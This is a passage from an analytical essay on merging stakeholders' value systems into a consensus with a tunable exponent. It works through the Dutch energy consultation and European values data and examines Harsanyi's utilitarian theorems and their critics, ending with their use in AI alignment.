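The results were worse for the links between values and options. At p = 1, all 30 entries are zero, which would mean that no value is relevant to any energy policy. At p = infinity, all 30 are 0.5. Neither result reflects what residents said. According to the averages at p = 2, 45% of residents connected leadership with the municipality taking the lead, 40% connected self-determination with residents generating their own energy, and 35% connected nature with concentrating large-scale generation in a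 few places. Only 0.4%, about three people, connected leadership with becoming a major supplier.

Both extremes lose these differences. The median treats all the links alike because even the most common one was not reported by a majority. The midrange does too, because at least one person reported each link and at least one did not, so a link reported by three people counts as much as one reported by 359. With either consensus, all six options would get the same score, although residents had given one of them six times as many points as another. The problem is likely to recur wherever stakeholders pick a few items from a long list, since participants here reported fewer than three of the 30 links on average.

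Any exponent strictly between 1 and infinity avoids this total loss. By the formula used for the five residents, a link that a share s of participants reported has the consensus entry

1 / (1 + ((1 − s)/s)^(1/(p−1)))

which always rises with s, so more common links keep higher entries. High settings do squeeze the entries together. At p = 3, the 45% link has an entry of 0.48 and the 0.4% link has 0.06. At p = 10 they have 0.49 and 0.35, so an idea that three people mentioned looks almost as relevant as one that hundreds did. For yes-or-no data, p = 2 has the further advantage that its entries are plain percentages, which anyone can read.

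### What the summary measures miss

To help decision-makers, Lera-Leri and colleagues measured how each setting changes the residuals, the gaps between individuals and the consensus. For the Dutch rankings, going from p = 1 to the egalitarian setting, p = infinity, cut the largest residual by 33%, from three positions to two, and raised the average by only 8%. But the egalitarian ranking ties every value. The residuals don't show this problem, because a consensus in the exact middle is never very far from anyone, whether or not it is useful.

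For the links, the largest residual halved, from 1 to 0.5, but the average rose much more sharply. The paper reports a sevenfold rise, while the published percentages imply an increase from about 0.09 to 0.5, which is more than fivefold and still a very poor trade-off.

Their other aid is a map of the exponents that uses two points. The transition point is halfway between the utilitarian and egalitarian results. Beyond the limit point, they regard the consensus as practically the same as the egalitarian one.

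| Data merged | Transition point | Limit point |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch rankings | About 3 | 13 |
| Dutch links | About 3 | 15 |
| European preferences, by population | Between 2 and 3 | 6 |
| European judgements, by population | Between 2 and 3 | 7 |

As in the building with five residents, the transition point does not show where a decision changes. In the European data, p = 2 is on the utilitarian side of both transition points, but a decision-maker who chose it as a mildly utilitarian compromise would still get the egalitarian answer on same-sex parenthood, which is the ban.

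The limit point has a similar weakness. Lera-Leri and colleagues place it where the minimised distance almost stops falling as p increases, but the consensus can still be changing at that point. In the Dutch rankings, cost-effectiveness leads the bottom three values by about 0.25 at p = 10. The lead shrinks slowly, so just above the limit point of 13 it would still be near 0.2, about four times the threshold for a tie. The map therefore labels settings just above 13 "fully egalitarian" even though they still rank the values, which the egalitarian setting does not.

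### A consensus that nobody holds

A more basic objection is that, at any setting, merging opposite interpretations of a value can produce one that nobody holds. Abia and colleagues point out that even people whose ranking matches the consensus may then feel unrepresented.

The Dutch egalitarian consensus differs from every participant on every entry, because each participant has a one or a zero for each link and the consensus has 0.5. In the European data, however, Hungary comes close to the egalitarian consensus, with all four of its judgements within 0.13 of it. "Permissiveness" covers both non-religious Icelanders who strongly approve of same-sex parenthood and non-religious Azerbaijanis who strongly disapprove, but the countries are spread along a range instead of forming two opposed camps.

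At p = 1, the European consensus is a combination of values that no real country has. Its grade for religiosity matches Austria's, its religious judgement of same-sex parenthood matches Switzerland's, and its non-religious judgement matches Portugal's. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a compromise has to combine something, but the consensus should not be taken for the outlook of a typical European country.

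Abia and colleagues suggest merging a value only if interpretations of it are similar enough, for example if their variance stays below a threshold. But judgements of same-sex parenthood range from −0.83 to 0.54 under religiosity and from −0.85 to 0.70 under permissiveness, so a strict threshold could exclude both values and leave nothing to merge.

In a master's thesis, Abia Alonso (2025) instead gave everyone the same interpretation of each value and reanalysed the European data for 36 countries, adding liberalism and conservatism. Religiosity ranked above permissiveness at every setting, as it did for Lera-Leri and colleagues when countries counted equally. But at p = infinity, religiosity was the top value only when the method kept the consensus close to countries' preferences among values; liberalism ranked first when the method used their judgements of actions instead.

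### Several agreements instead of one

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' method lets stakeholders form separate groups, each with its own agreement. They compared it with the single consensus on both datasets, using 876 Dutch participants and 36 countries, and scored how satisfied each stakeholder was with the result. Far fewer stakeholders had very low scores with several agreements than with the utilitarian consensus. In Europe, even two groups were enough for a clear improvement.

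Some improvement was inevitable, because smaller groups can always fit their members more closely. With the strictest tolerances, the Dutch participants split into 45 groups, many with only one person. The comparison also favours the new method because it maximises the same satisfaction score within each group, while the utilitarian and egalitarian settings minimise other quantities. A single consensus at p = 2 would have been a closer rival, but the paper does not include one.

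The scoring method strongly affects the results for the European data. It divides each gap between a stakeholder and the consensus by one minus the stakeholder's weight for the value concerned, then squares the result, so gaps count more on values the stakeholder cares about. Georgia's weight for religiosity is 0.94 and Czechia's is 0.22, so a gap of the same size on a judgement under religiosity counts (0.78/0.06)², or 169, times as much for Georgia as for Czechia. Any single consensus will therefore score very badly for Georgia.

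The two European groups are still informative. One consists mainly of Eastern European countries, with Italy and Portugal, and leans towards religiosity. The other is mostly Western and leans towards permissiveness. The paper says that the religious group rates both same-sex parenthood and divorce higher, but the country data contradict this, so the labels on the two results are probably swapped. With the labels corrected, the Western group approves of both actions under both values. The religious group disapproves of same-sex parenthood under both values, and rates divorce at −0.37 under religiosity and 0.15 under permissiveness. Since it gives religiosity more than half the weight, its overall score for divorce is −0.11 or lower.

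So the religious group would reject divorce, which every published single consensus permits. Separate agreements suit countries because they can have different family laws. Súdwest-Fryslân, however, has to make a single decision about whether to become a major energy supplier. With middling tolerances, its residents formed eight groups, and that option came first in one and last in another. The municipality could vary some measures by district, but it would have to merge the eight agreements again to make this decision.

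## What a distance between value systems measures

Whether a municipality merges 795 individual value systems or eight group agreements, someone ends up further from the result than everyone else. Papers in this field tend to describe that person as badly off. Abia and colleagues, for example, present the egalitarian setting as fairness for "disadvantaged stakeholders", and Lera-Leri and colleagues write that the utilitarian consensus "maximises the total welfare". The formula doesn't measure how people fare, so these descriptions are accurate only if welfare falls as distance from the consensus grows.

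### Disagreement, harm and disadvantage

People can disagree with a consensus, suffer from decisions based on it, or be disadvantaged in life. A distance measures only disagreement.

Suppose the consensus grade for privacy over safety in the building with the entrance camera is 0.45, so safety comes first and the camera records. Measured by distance, a resident whose own grade is 0.1 is worse off than a resident at 0.55, because the first is 0.35 away from the consensus and the second is only 0.1 away. Yet only the first resident gets the decision they want.

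Whether a resident welcomes a decision also doesn't determine whether it harms them. The resident who objects to the camera on principle may travel most of the year and rarely walk past it. A resident who supports recording may have an abusive former partner who later gets hold of the footage.

The formula is even further from measuring disadvantage in life. In the European data, Denmark's grade for religiosity over permissiveness is 0.24 and Croatia's is 0.61. The egalitarian consensus is 0.58, so Denmark is 0.34 away, close to the maximum of 0.36, and Croatia is 0.03 away. Denmark is one of the richest countries in Europe and Croatia is considerably poorer, yet under the egalitarian criterion Denmark is among the worst-off stakeholders and Croatia is among the best-off.

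The same data also do not show harm to minorities within a stakeholder. The egalitarian consensus favoured a ban on same-sex couples raising children, which would hurt those couples most, in Georgia as much as in Denmark. But Georgia's entries are averages over its citizens, who mostly disapprove of same-sex couples raising children, so the harm to a Georgian couple does not increase Georgia's distance from the consensus.

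Abia and colleagues' example, a proposal to replace stairs with ramps, has a similar problem. A wheelchair user and a sympathetic neighbour may give accessibility the same grade, even though only the wheelchair user is unable to get into the building. If most people care moderately about accessibility, the wheelchair user could be near the centre. The person furthest away could be a comfortable homeowner with strong views about historic staircases, in which case setting p to infinity would help the homeowner.

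*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader version of this objection, which applies to preferences in general. It argues that merging the preferences people report may not track welfare or what is morally acceptable. Grades between abstract values are even further removed from welfare than reported preferences are, because they don't refer to any outcome.

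There is still a reasonable case for caring about distance. Living under rules that express someone else's values can be a burden in itself, and people may have a claim to be represented however well their lives are going. Measuring disagreement also means the organiser doesn't have to judge whose life is going badly. But this argument is about representation, so it would support names like "least total disagreement" and "least maximum disagreement". Harsanyi and Rawls, the thinkers behind the usual labels, don't make this argument. Harsanyi's theorems concern people's utilities, and Rawls compares people by their share of goods such as income and basic liberties.

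### How fast a loss grows

If distance tracks welfare, so that people lose more the further they are from the consensus, the utilitarian answer depends on how the loss grows with distance. If every extra 0.1 of distance adds the same loss, the total loss is smallest at the median (p = 1). If the loss grows with the square of the distance, the total is smallest at the mean (p = 2).

With squared losses, the five residents lose 0.49 in total at the median grade of 0.2 and 0.39 at the mean of 0.34. A utilitarian who believed that losses grow this way would choose p = 2. The utilitarian aim of minimising total loss doesn't by itself imply p = 1, because the total depends on how much each person loses from a given disagreement, which utilitarianism leaves open.

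Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues describe p = 1 as the setting for "maximum utility", but their utility score squares each gap, so the total score is highest at a mean weighted towards the stakeholders who care most about the value. In their example, four friends rate the safety of travelling by private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 out of 7. The median is 3 and the plain mean is 3.5. Under the paper's definition of utility, the best compromise is about 3.05, because the friend who cares most about safety gave the car a 3.

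The same reasoning covers every finite exponent. If each resident's loss grew with the sixth power of distance, the utilitarian consensus would be the one at p = 6, which puts privacy first and keeps the camera off. So someone who sets p = 6 could be giving moral priority to people with large disagreements, or could be an ordinary utilitarian who thinks that losses rise very steeply. Justifying the first position requires a moral argument, while the second requires evidence about how people's losses grow with distance. Since both positions lead to the same consensus, "ethical principle" is a misleading name for p.

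Losses may not follow a smooth curve. If residents care only about whether the camera records, small changes in the consensus don't affect them until the decision flips. Suppose each of the four loses 1 unit of welfare if the camera is off, and the fifth loses 5 units if it is on. The total loss is then smaller with the camera off, at 4 units rather than 5. But the consensus at p = 1 stays at 0.2 and the camera records, because the grades don't measure how much each person stands to lose.

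The egalitarian criterion avoids one of these difficulties. If everyone's loss rises with distance along the same curve, whatever its shape, the person with the largest distance also has the largest loss.

### Comparing gains and comparing levels

This difference between sums and maximums is part of a more general result. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) imagine a planner who must rank options for society, given a number for how well each person would fare under each option. Building on work by the economist Amartya Sen, they ask which comparisons between people the planner needs to make.

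If no comparison between people is possible, the other conditions leave only dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail. This is a version of a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Either of two kinds of comparison allows other rules. Adding up welfare requires comparable units, which let the planner tell whether one person gains more than another loses, but not which of them is better off. Helping the worst-off requires comparable levels, which let the planner tell who is better off, but not whose gain is bigger.

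The numbers below show why. Dana and Eli are two neighbours, and each cell gives Dana's welfare first.

| Welfare numbers | Camera on | Camera off | Higher sum | Better for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 and 0 | 9 and 9 | On | Off |
| Eli's numbers raised by 20 | 25 and 20 | 9 and 29 | On | On |
| Square root of every original number | 5 and 0 | 3 and 3 | Off | Off |

Raising Eli's numbers leaves all gains and losses unchanged. Eli still gains 9 when the camera goes off and Dana still loses 16, so the sum favours the same option. But Dana becomes the worst-off person when the camera is off, which reverses the egalitarian rule's choice. Taking square roots preserves who is better off than whom, but it shrinks Dana's large loss enough to change which option the sum favours.

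Distances all lie on one scale with a natural zero, but comparing them between people requires two assumptions. The first is that everyone at zero distance is equally well off, so a resident living in poverty who agrees with the consensus is treated as if they could not be doing better. The second is that a gap of 0.1 is the same loss for everyone. If a gap were five times as great a loss for the fifth resident as for each of the others, the total loss would be 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 at a grade of 0.2 and 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 at 0.9. The utilitarian consensus would then move from 0.2 to 0.9, although nobody had changed a grade.

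Better measurement would help but might not settle the matter. d'Aspremont and Gevers think that a planner who can compare people at all should be able to compare both units and levels. Roberts (2006) finds that even then, the feasible rules have to ignore a range of distributional issues.

### Scales, habits and mistakes

The numbers people report also depend on how they use the scale. Relative to a consensus of 0.5, the fifth resident's grade of 0.9 is 0.4 away, and the other four residents' grades of 0.2 are 0.3 away. If the fifth resident were cautious and reported every preference at half strength, the same conviction would be graded 0.7. That resident would then be only 0.2 away, and the other four would be the worst off.

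Wording alone changes the egalitarian outcome, as a deliberate misreport does. Here it switches the camera on. The median does not change, although the example of the fivefold loss showed that it is very sensitive to how much weight people's losses deserve.

Some people use the ends of a scale freely and others stay near the middle. Survey researchers call these habits response styles, and they can vary between countries. An analyst could stretch everyone's answers to cover the same range, but this would remove real differences in conviction as well as differences in style. The analyst can't tell the two apart from the grades alone.

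Many methods avoid the question by giving everyone the same total. In the Dutch energy consultation, a resident who cared intensely about energy policy had the same 100 points as one who barely cared. This is a sensible way to give people an equal say, but it does not measure what they stand to lose.

How people's weights are scaled can determine who is worst off. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, point out that multiplying all of a person's weights by the same positive number leaves that person's preferences unchanged. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention, for example by making the weights or their squares add up to 1.

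Weights can be scaled so that they add up to 1 or so that their squares do. Both conventions describe the same preferences but give different distances, which can change who is worst off. Suppose the consensus gives two values weights of 0.7 and 0.3, Ivy gives them 1 and 0, and Jon gives them 0.45 and 0.55. With these weights, which add up to 1, Ivy's straight-line distance from the consensus is 0.42 and Jon's is 0.35, so Ivy is worst off. If all the weights are rescaled so that their squares add up to 1, the distances become 0.40 and 0.48, and Jon is worst off.

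Respondents' mistakes matter more at high exponents. If one respondent in a thousand ticks the wrong end of a scale, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 0.5% among five residents but 55% among 795. Larger surveys usually reduce the effect of errors, but at p = infinity they increase it, because each extra respondent is another chance for a mistake to set the midrange.

For the Dutch data, software estimated the links between values and options by adjusting an initial guess to fit what each participant chose and wrote. If it misread the responses of the three or so residents behind the link between leadership and becoming a major energy supplier, correcting the mistake would change the consensus entry from 0.004 to 0 at p = 2, and from 0.5 to 0 at p = infinity.

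*CubeDAgger* (2025), a paper on teaching robots by imitation, uses the same mathematics to combine actions proposed by a human expert and by several copies of a learned controller. Its stated aim is a consensus that is fair but excludes anomalous opinions, with an exponent suited to how the proposals are spread out. A proposal far from all the others is probably an error in robotics, but among people it may also be a sincere conviction, so an organiser who wants to use a high exponent should first check the most extreme answers by hand.

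### Measuring distance by actions

One proposed improvement is to compare what value systems recommend instead of the weights they contain. Abia and colleagues call the aim "minimal decision divergence": the consensus should rank actions as much like the stakeholders do as possible. The thesis by Abia Alonso, in which all stakeholders share one interpretation of each value, develops a version of this. It first computes each stakeholder's overall judgement J of an action a, using the weights w and the shared judgements v:

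J(a) = w₁ × v₁(a) + w₂ × v₂(a) + …

The consensus then minimises the gaps between its own overall judgements and those of the stakeholders, with the exponent p applied to each gap.

In the thesis's example, three people judge commuting by private car. One cares only about individual freedom, which favours driving (+1). Another cares only about the environment and the third only about efficient transport, and both of these values oppose driving (−1). The action-based method gives these results:

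| Exponent p | Freedom | Environment | Efficiency | Overall judgement of driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Infinity | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The action-based method improves on comparing weights. The environmentalist and the supporter of efficiency want the same thing despite having completely different weights, and only the action-based method counts them as a majority. The thesis reports that the weight-based method gives equal weights at every p, but at p = 1 this is only one of many tied results, since every possible set of weights gives the same total distance.

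However, the improvement disappears in simple cases. Abia Alonso proves that the two methods agree at p = 2 and whenever there are only two values or two stakeholders. The residents' dispute involves only privacy and safety, so measuring distance by actions doesn't change the result. If recording scores +1 for safety and −1 for privacy, the four residents judge it at 0.6 and the fifth at −0.8. The egalitarian consensus is −0.1, so the camera still stays off.

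With more values, the method can fail to determine their order. The thesis argues that the solution is unique for any p above 1. This is true of the judgements of actions, but the weights behind them may not be unique. In the commuting example, any split of the weight between environment and efficiency would give the same judgement of driving.

The European reanalysis has the same problem, with four values and only two actions. At p = infinity, the published weights are 0.26 for religiosity, 0.09 for permissiveness, 0.34 for liberalism and 0.31 for conservatism, which puts liberalism first. Weights of 0.35, 0.19, 0.25 and 0.21 put religiosity first, yet give the same judgements of divorce and same-sex parenthood to two decimal places. The tie does no harm if the system is used only for those two actions, but the result for any other action could depend on which of the tied solutions the software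 returned.

At any finite p, entering "record the lobby", "record the stairs" and "record the lift" separately in the list of actions also gives recording three times the influence it would have as a single entry. Abia and colleagues say that their principle suits cases with few possible actions, and that working from a sample of actions would only approximate it. Abia Alonso therefore recommends the weight-based method for AI systems that may face situations nobody has listed.

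Even with a good list, a larger gap between judgements doesn't always mean a less welcome decision. If the consensus judges an action at 0.1 and the action is therefore permitted, a stakeholder at 0.9 has a gap of 0.8 and gets the result they want, while one at −0.1 has a gap of 0.2 and doesn't. The tolerances in Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' method are meant to keep decisions close, but a resident who grades privacy over safety at 0.45 and tolerates a move of 0.1 could end up at 0.55, which reverses the order of the values and switches off the camera. Counting how often the consensus and a stakeholder would choose differently would fit the stated aim better. Abia and colleagues' definition allows this, since it can use rankings of actions instead of scores.

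None of these versions measures harm. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that asking people about decisions "conflates the means with the ends". In earlier studies of organ allocation, participants chose which of two patients should have priority. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked participants what results they wanted from the whole system, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplantation and equity, and then searched for the policy that best achieved them. Judged by those preferences, their policy reached 95% of the best result possible with hindsight, while current US policy reached 66%.

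They merged participants' preferences to maximise total welfare and left other rules for later work, so their results don't show whether a sum is the right rule. But outcomes are a better starting point than distances for either criterion. In the building, the organiser would need to know how likely each resident is to be burgled and how much being recorded would harm each of them. A rule for helping the worst-off could then protect the resident most at risk, even if that resident gave an ordinary grade.

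## Harsanyi's case for the sum

Harsanyi's arguments for adding up start from outcomes and what each person stands to gain or lose. He gave them in two papers, from 1953 and 1955, which build on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk. That theory measures how much people value an outcome by the gambles they would accept to get it. According to Weymark's *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)* (2013), most economists at the time thought such utilities were irrelevant to social welfare, but Harsanyi argued the opposite. Applied to value systems, his reasoning supports adding up people's losses, but it doesn't settle how fast a loss grows with distance, and so which p to use.

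### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, imagines a millionaire who prefers capitalism because socialism would make them a badly paid official. This is a personal preference rather than a moral judgement. He argues that it would become a moral judgement if the millionaire chose as though they had the same chance of ending up in any position in either society.

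This chooser, the impartial observer, faces a gamble. In a society of n people, each position has a probability of 1/n. A rational observer maximises expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up:

(1/n) × (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)

This is the society's average utility. As long as the number of people is fixed, whatever maximises the average also maximises the sum.

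The observer has to imagine having each person's tastes as well as their position, so someone who hates fish shouldn't judge a fish lover's dinner by their own disgust. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, object that it is unclear who is judging once the observer has set aside every preference of their own. They also question the assumption that the observer is equally likely to be anyone. Not knowing who one will be doesn't make every identity equally likely, and observers who used other probabilities would give people unequal weights. Requiring equal chances as a matter of fairness would add a moral premise to an argument that was meant to need very few.

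In the building with the entrance camera, the observer has a four in five chance of being a resident who grades privacy over safety at 0.2, and a one in five chance of being the one who grades it at 0.9. The utilitarian consensus of 0.2 gives an expected distance of 0.14, while the egalitarian consensus of 0.55 gives 0.35. An observer who wants the smallest average distance therefore picks the utilitarian consensus, under which the camera records.

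### The exponent as caution

A different observer might worry more about one large distance than several small ones. Suppose this observer counts a distance d as a loss of d^p. Minimising the expected loss then gives the same consensus as minimising the sum of d^p over all stakeholders. So p can represent the observer's caution about ending up far from the consensus.

For example, the observer faces a coin toss in which heads leaves them in perfect agreement with the consensus and tails leaves them 0.7 away. The table shows the certain distance that would be as bad as the toss, which is 0.7 × (1/2)^(1/p), and the consensus that the same observer would choose for the building.

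| Exponent p | Certain distance as bad as the toss | Consensus in the building |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Infinity | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The camera goes off only above p = 5.8, so the observer must accept a guaranteed distance of about 0.62 to avoid the toss. This is very cautious, since the toss has an even chance of perfect agreement. In the town with 4,000 residents against one, where the order of the values reverses near p = 30, the guaranteed distance is 0.68. Salas-Molina and colleagues found most settings of p hard to interpret, but a resident could answer a question about a coin toss.

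The egalitarian setting, p = infinity, violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Given a good, a middling and a bad prospect, the axiom requires that a gamble between the good and the bad be preferred to the middling one if the chance of the bad one is small enough. An observer at p = infinity never prefers the gamble, however small that chance is. This observer would choose a certain distance of 0.35 over a one-in-a-million risk of 0.36 with perfect agreement otherwise. Harsanyi thought this degree of caution irrational, which is the core of his dispute with Rawls.

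### The aggregation theorem

The 1955 paper adds an argument that needs no imagined observer. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences among gambles obey expected utility theory.
- Society's ranking of the same gambles obeys it too.
- If at least one person prefers one gamble to another and nobody has the opposite preference, society also prefers it. If everyone is indifferent, so is society. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

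Besides continuity, expected utility theory requires a complete and consistent ranking. It also requires independence, which means that adding the same chance of a third prospect to two gambles doesn't change which is better.

From these premises it follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove a two-person case using fruit as the example. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut a utility of 0 for each of them. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. Society's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. They work out how much society must value giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

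1. Compare two coin tosses. In the "together" toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the "apart" toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.
2. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so society must be indifferent too.
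3. Society values each toss at the average of its results, and two coconuts are worth 0. The apple and strawberry together are therefore worth as much as the apple with a coconut for Bob, plus the strawberry with a coconut for Ann.
4. If Bob gets a coconut anyway, only Ann's preferences matter. She is indifferent between an apple and a chance a of a banana, so her apple is worth a × w, where w is society's value for giving her a banana and Bob a coconut. In the same way, Bob's strawberry is worth s × v.
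5. The total is w × a + v × s, which is a weighted sum.

Harsanyi's argument depends mostly on step 2, which rules out society caring whether good luck comes to both people together or to one while the other gets a coconut. Anyone who minds unequal results will want to object to this step.

The proof also assumes that every combination of individual results is possible. This is true of fruit, but the building can't have a consensus of 0.2 for one resident and 0.9 for another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem holds without this assumption, though the weights may then not be unique.

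### Weights and losses

For value systems, the theorem implies that society should minimise a weighted sum of stakeholders' losses. The corresponding value of p depends on how fast losses grow with distance. The theorem doesn't determine the losses or the weights.

Any positive weights satisfy it, so even if losses are proportional to distance, the consensus in the building could be 0.2 or 0.9. Harsanyi gets equal weights by adding another axiom, that society should treat everyone's utility alike. But utility has no natural unit, so equal weights mean little until everyone's utilities are on a common scale. In 1955 Harsanyi accepted that different observers would reach different weights, and Mongin and Pivato regret that he later gave up this view.

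However, the theorem restricts the reasons for choosing a particular p. Suppose all five residents are neutral about risk. Each then finds a coin toss between consensus grades of 0.2 and 0.9 as good as 0.55 for certain, because the expected distance is 0.35 in both cases. By the Pareto principle, society must be indifferent as well. Society is indifferent at p = 1, because the expected total distance is 1.75 either way. At p = 2 it prefers the certain 0.55, because the squared distances add up to 0.61, compared with an expected 1.23 for the coin toss. It also prefers certainty at every higher p.

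If the residents dislike large distances so much that their losses grow with the square of the distance, all five will prefer 0.55 to the toss, and p = 2 is correct. On Harsanyi's premises, p should therefore match the stakeholders' attitude to risk. An organiser who raises p further out of concern for outliers violates the Pareto principle.

Such violations can go against what everyone wants. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a coin toss decides which of two people gets 81 units of welfare and which gets 9. A second toss would instead decide who gets 64 and who gets 25. Each person expects 45 from the first toss and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. A society that adds up the square roots of their welfare, to favour whoever has less, scores the first toss at 12 and the second at 13, so it chooses the second against both people's preferences. Supporters of priority for the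 worse-off must either accept such results or give priority based on what people can expect rather than what they end up with.

Using a single p also means assuming that all stakeholders are equally cautious. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the theorem implies this if we also assume that it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being. They argue that it is not credible that everyone has the same attitude to risk, and the assumption is no more credible for 795 Dutch residents.

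### Does the sum measure welfare?

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that Harsanyi's utilities represent preferences and need not measure welfare. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a certain $500. Their utilities for $0, $500 and $1,000 might be 0, 4 and 9. Mongin and Pivato explain that the numbers only represent the person's choice between gambles, so the larger rise from 4 to 9 doesn't show that the second $500 would benefit this person more than the first. Taking the square root of every utility, including those of the gambles, would preserve all the person's preferences but change the numbers to 0, 2 and 3, and the first $500 would then seem to be worth more. The original numbers are special only because they make a gamble's utility equal to the average utility of its outcomes.

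If utility and well-being differ, a sum of utilities isn't a sum of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider what happens if utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then score higher than one with 10 and one with 0, although total well-being is the same. A society that ranked outcomes this way would satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises without being utilitarian.

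Harsanyi replied that these utilities reflect more than a taste for gambling, because they explain why people take risks by how much the possible results matter to them. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) adds that calling one utility gain larger than another has a definite meaning, given by which gambles a person would choose. This is true, but critics can still ask why choices between gambles should measure how much someone benefits.

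The philosopher Hilary Greaves offers a better defence in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory, talk of well-being didn't refer to one precise quantity, just as "twice the size" could refer to a box's height or its volume. On her view, Harsanyi was therefore free to use gambles to make the idea precise, and the dispute is largely about words. Mongin and Pivato are more cautious. They think the critics have shown only that utilities based on gambles might fail to measure welfare, not that they do fail.

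Greaves's defence works reasonably well for well-being, but it can't justify treating distance as utility, because the grades already fix the scale of a distance. If gambles define how much a loss matters, whether a distance of 0.7 is twice as bad as one of 0.35 depends on which gambles each stakeholder would choose. The data that Lera-Leri and colleagues merged contain no such choices, so they can't support p = 1 over p = 2, or the reverse.

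### Fair chances and separate people

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged the premise that society should obey expected utility theory. In his example, as Mongin and Pivato present it, only one of two people can have a benefit worth 1 unit. Society can give it to the first person outright or toss a coin for it. The sum is 1 whoever gets the benefit, so a society that follows Harsanyi's rule is indifferent between the two options. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person "a fair shake".

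The same problem arises in merging. Suppose one stakeholder is at 0.2 and another is at 0.9, and the choice is between adopting 0.2 outright and tossing a coin between 0.2 and 0.9. The two grades have the same score whatever p is, so a planner who averages the scores of the possible results sees no advantage in the toss, although the stakeholder at 0.9 would.

Harsanyi replied that society should meet the same standards of rationality as individuals, which, as Sen pointed out, assumes what is in dispute. He also argued that people's identities already result from a "great lottery of life", so another toss adds no fairness. This argument does little for someone who already knows that they are the second person, because the lottery of life is over for them and the coin toss is their only remaining chance.

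But Diamond's objection doesn't automatically support the egalitarian criterion. Mongin and Pivato describe a choice between giving two people 3 and 1 units for certain and tossing a coin to decide who gets 4 and who gets 0. The toss gives both people the same prospects, with 2 units each on average, but it always leaves one of them with nothing. Someone concerned with fair chances would prefer the toss, while someone concerned with whoever ends up worst off would prefer the certain 3 and 1. The egalitarian consensus fits the second concern, since it depends on the distances people actually end up with.

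Rawls's best-known complaint about utilitarianism is that it ignores the separateness of persons. Someone may sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. There is no such compensation between different people. Moving the consensus from 0.55 to 0.2 brings it 0.35 closer to each of the four residents and 0.35 further from the fifth, who gets nothing in return.

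The impartial observer argument is vulnerable to this complaint because it turns the fates of five people into the odds of a single chooser. The aggregation theorem is easier to defend, since its Pareto principle refers only to how things go for each individual. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the principle as an expression of ethical individualism. However, it covers only cases where nobody objects. To settle conflicts between people, the theorem also requires society to rank gambles as a single rational person would, and Rawls's complaint puts that requirement in doubt. Someone who rejects the requirement can respect every unanimous preference and still refuse to let many small gains outweigh one large loss.

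### Disagreement about facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the probabilities are given and the same for everyone. Mongin and Pivato explain that when people have their own beliefs about how likely things are, the premises contradict each other except in special cases. If two people have different utilities, all the premises can hold only if their probabilities are identical.

The difficulty comes from people who agree for incompatible reasons. Suppose Dana wants a permanent camera and Eli wants none. They consider a trial year, after which the camera will stay if burglaries have fallen and go if they haven't. Dana is 60% sure that burglaries will fall, and Eli is 60% sure that they won't. Each would gain 20 units from getting their way and lose 10 otherwise. Both therefore expect 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 from the trial and prefer it to doing nothing. Under the Pareto principle, society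 should go ahead, even though Dana's and Eli's estimates conflict and at least one of them must be wrong about the odds.

This matters for value systems because judgements of actions mix beliefs with values. Someone who rates recording at 0.8 for promoting safety is partly making a prediction about burglaries. Merging that judgement with a sceptic's 0.1 averages over a factual disagreement that evidence might resolve.

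### Applying the theorem to AI

Some AI alignment researchers have used Harsanyi's theorem to argue that an AI system should maximise a weighted sum of human utilities. The argument assumes that both the system and the people it serves obey expected utility theory, and that the system follows their unanimous preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the argument, partly because people often find options incomparable, in which case no utility function represents their preferences. They also argue that an AI system doesn't have to obey expected utility theory, since designers could build one whose preferences are consistent only locally.

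They also doubt that reported preferences track welfare. This matters because the theorem applies most naturally to preferences about one's own welfare. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Counting the answers equally may measure enjoyment fairly, but it is a poor way to decide whether the company should offer the feature. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. Grades of preference between values likewise mix what people want for themselves with what they think is right.

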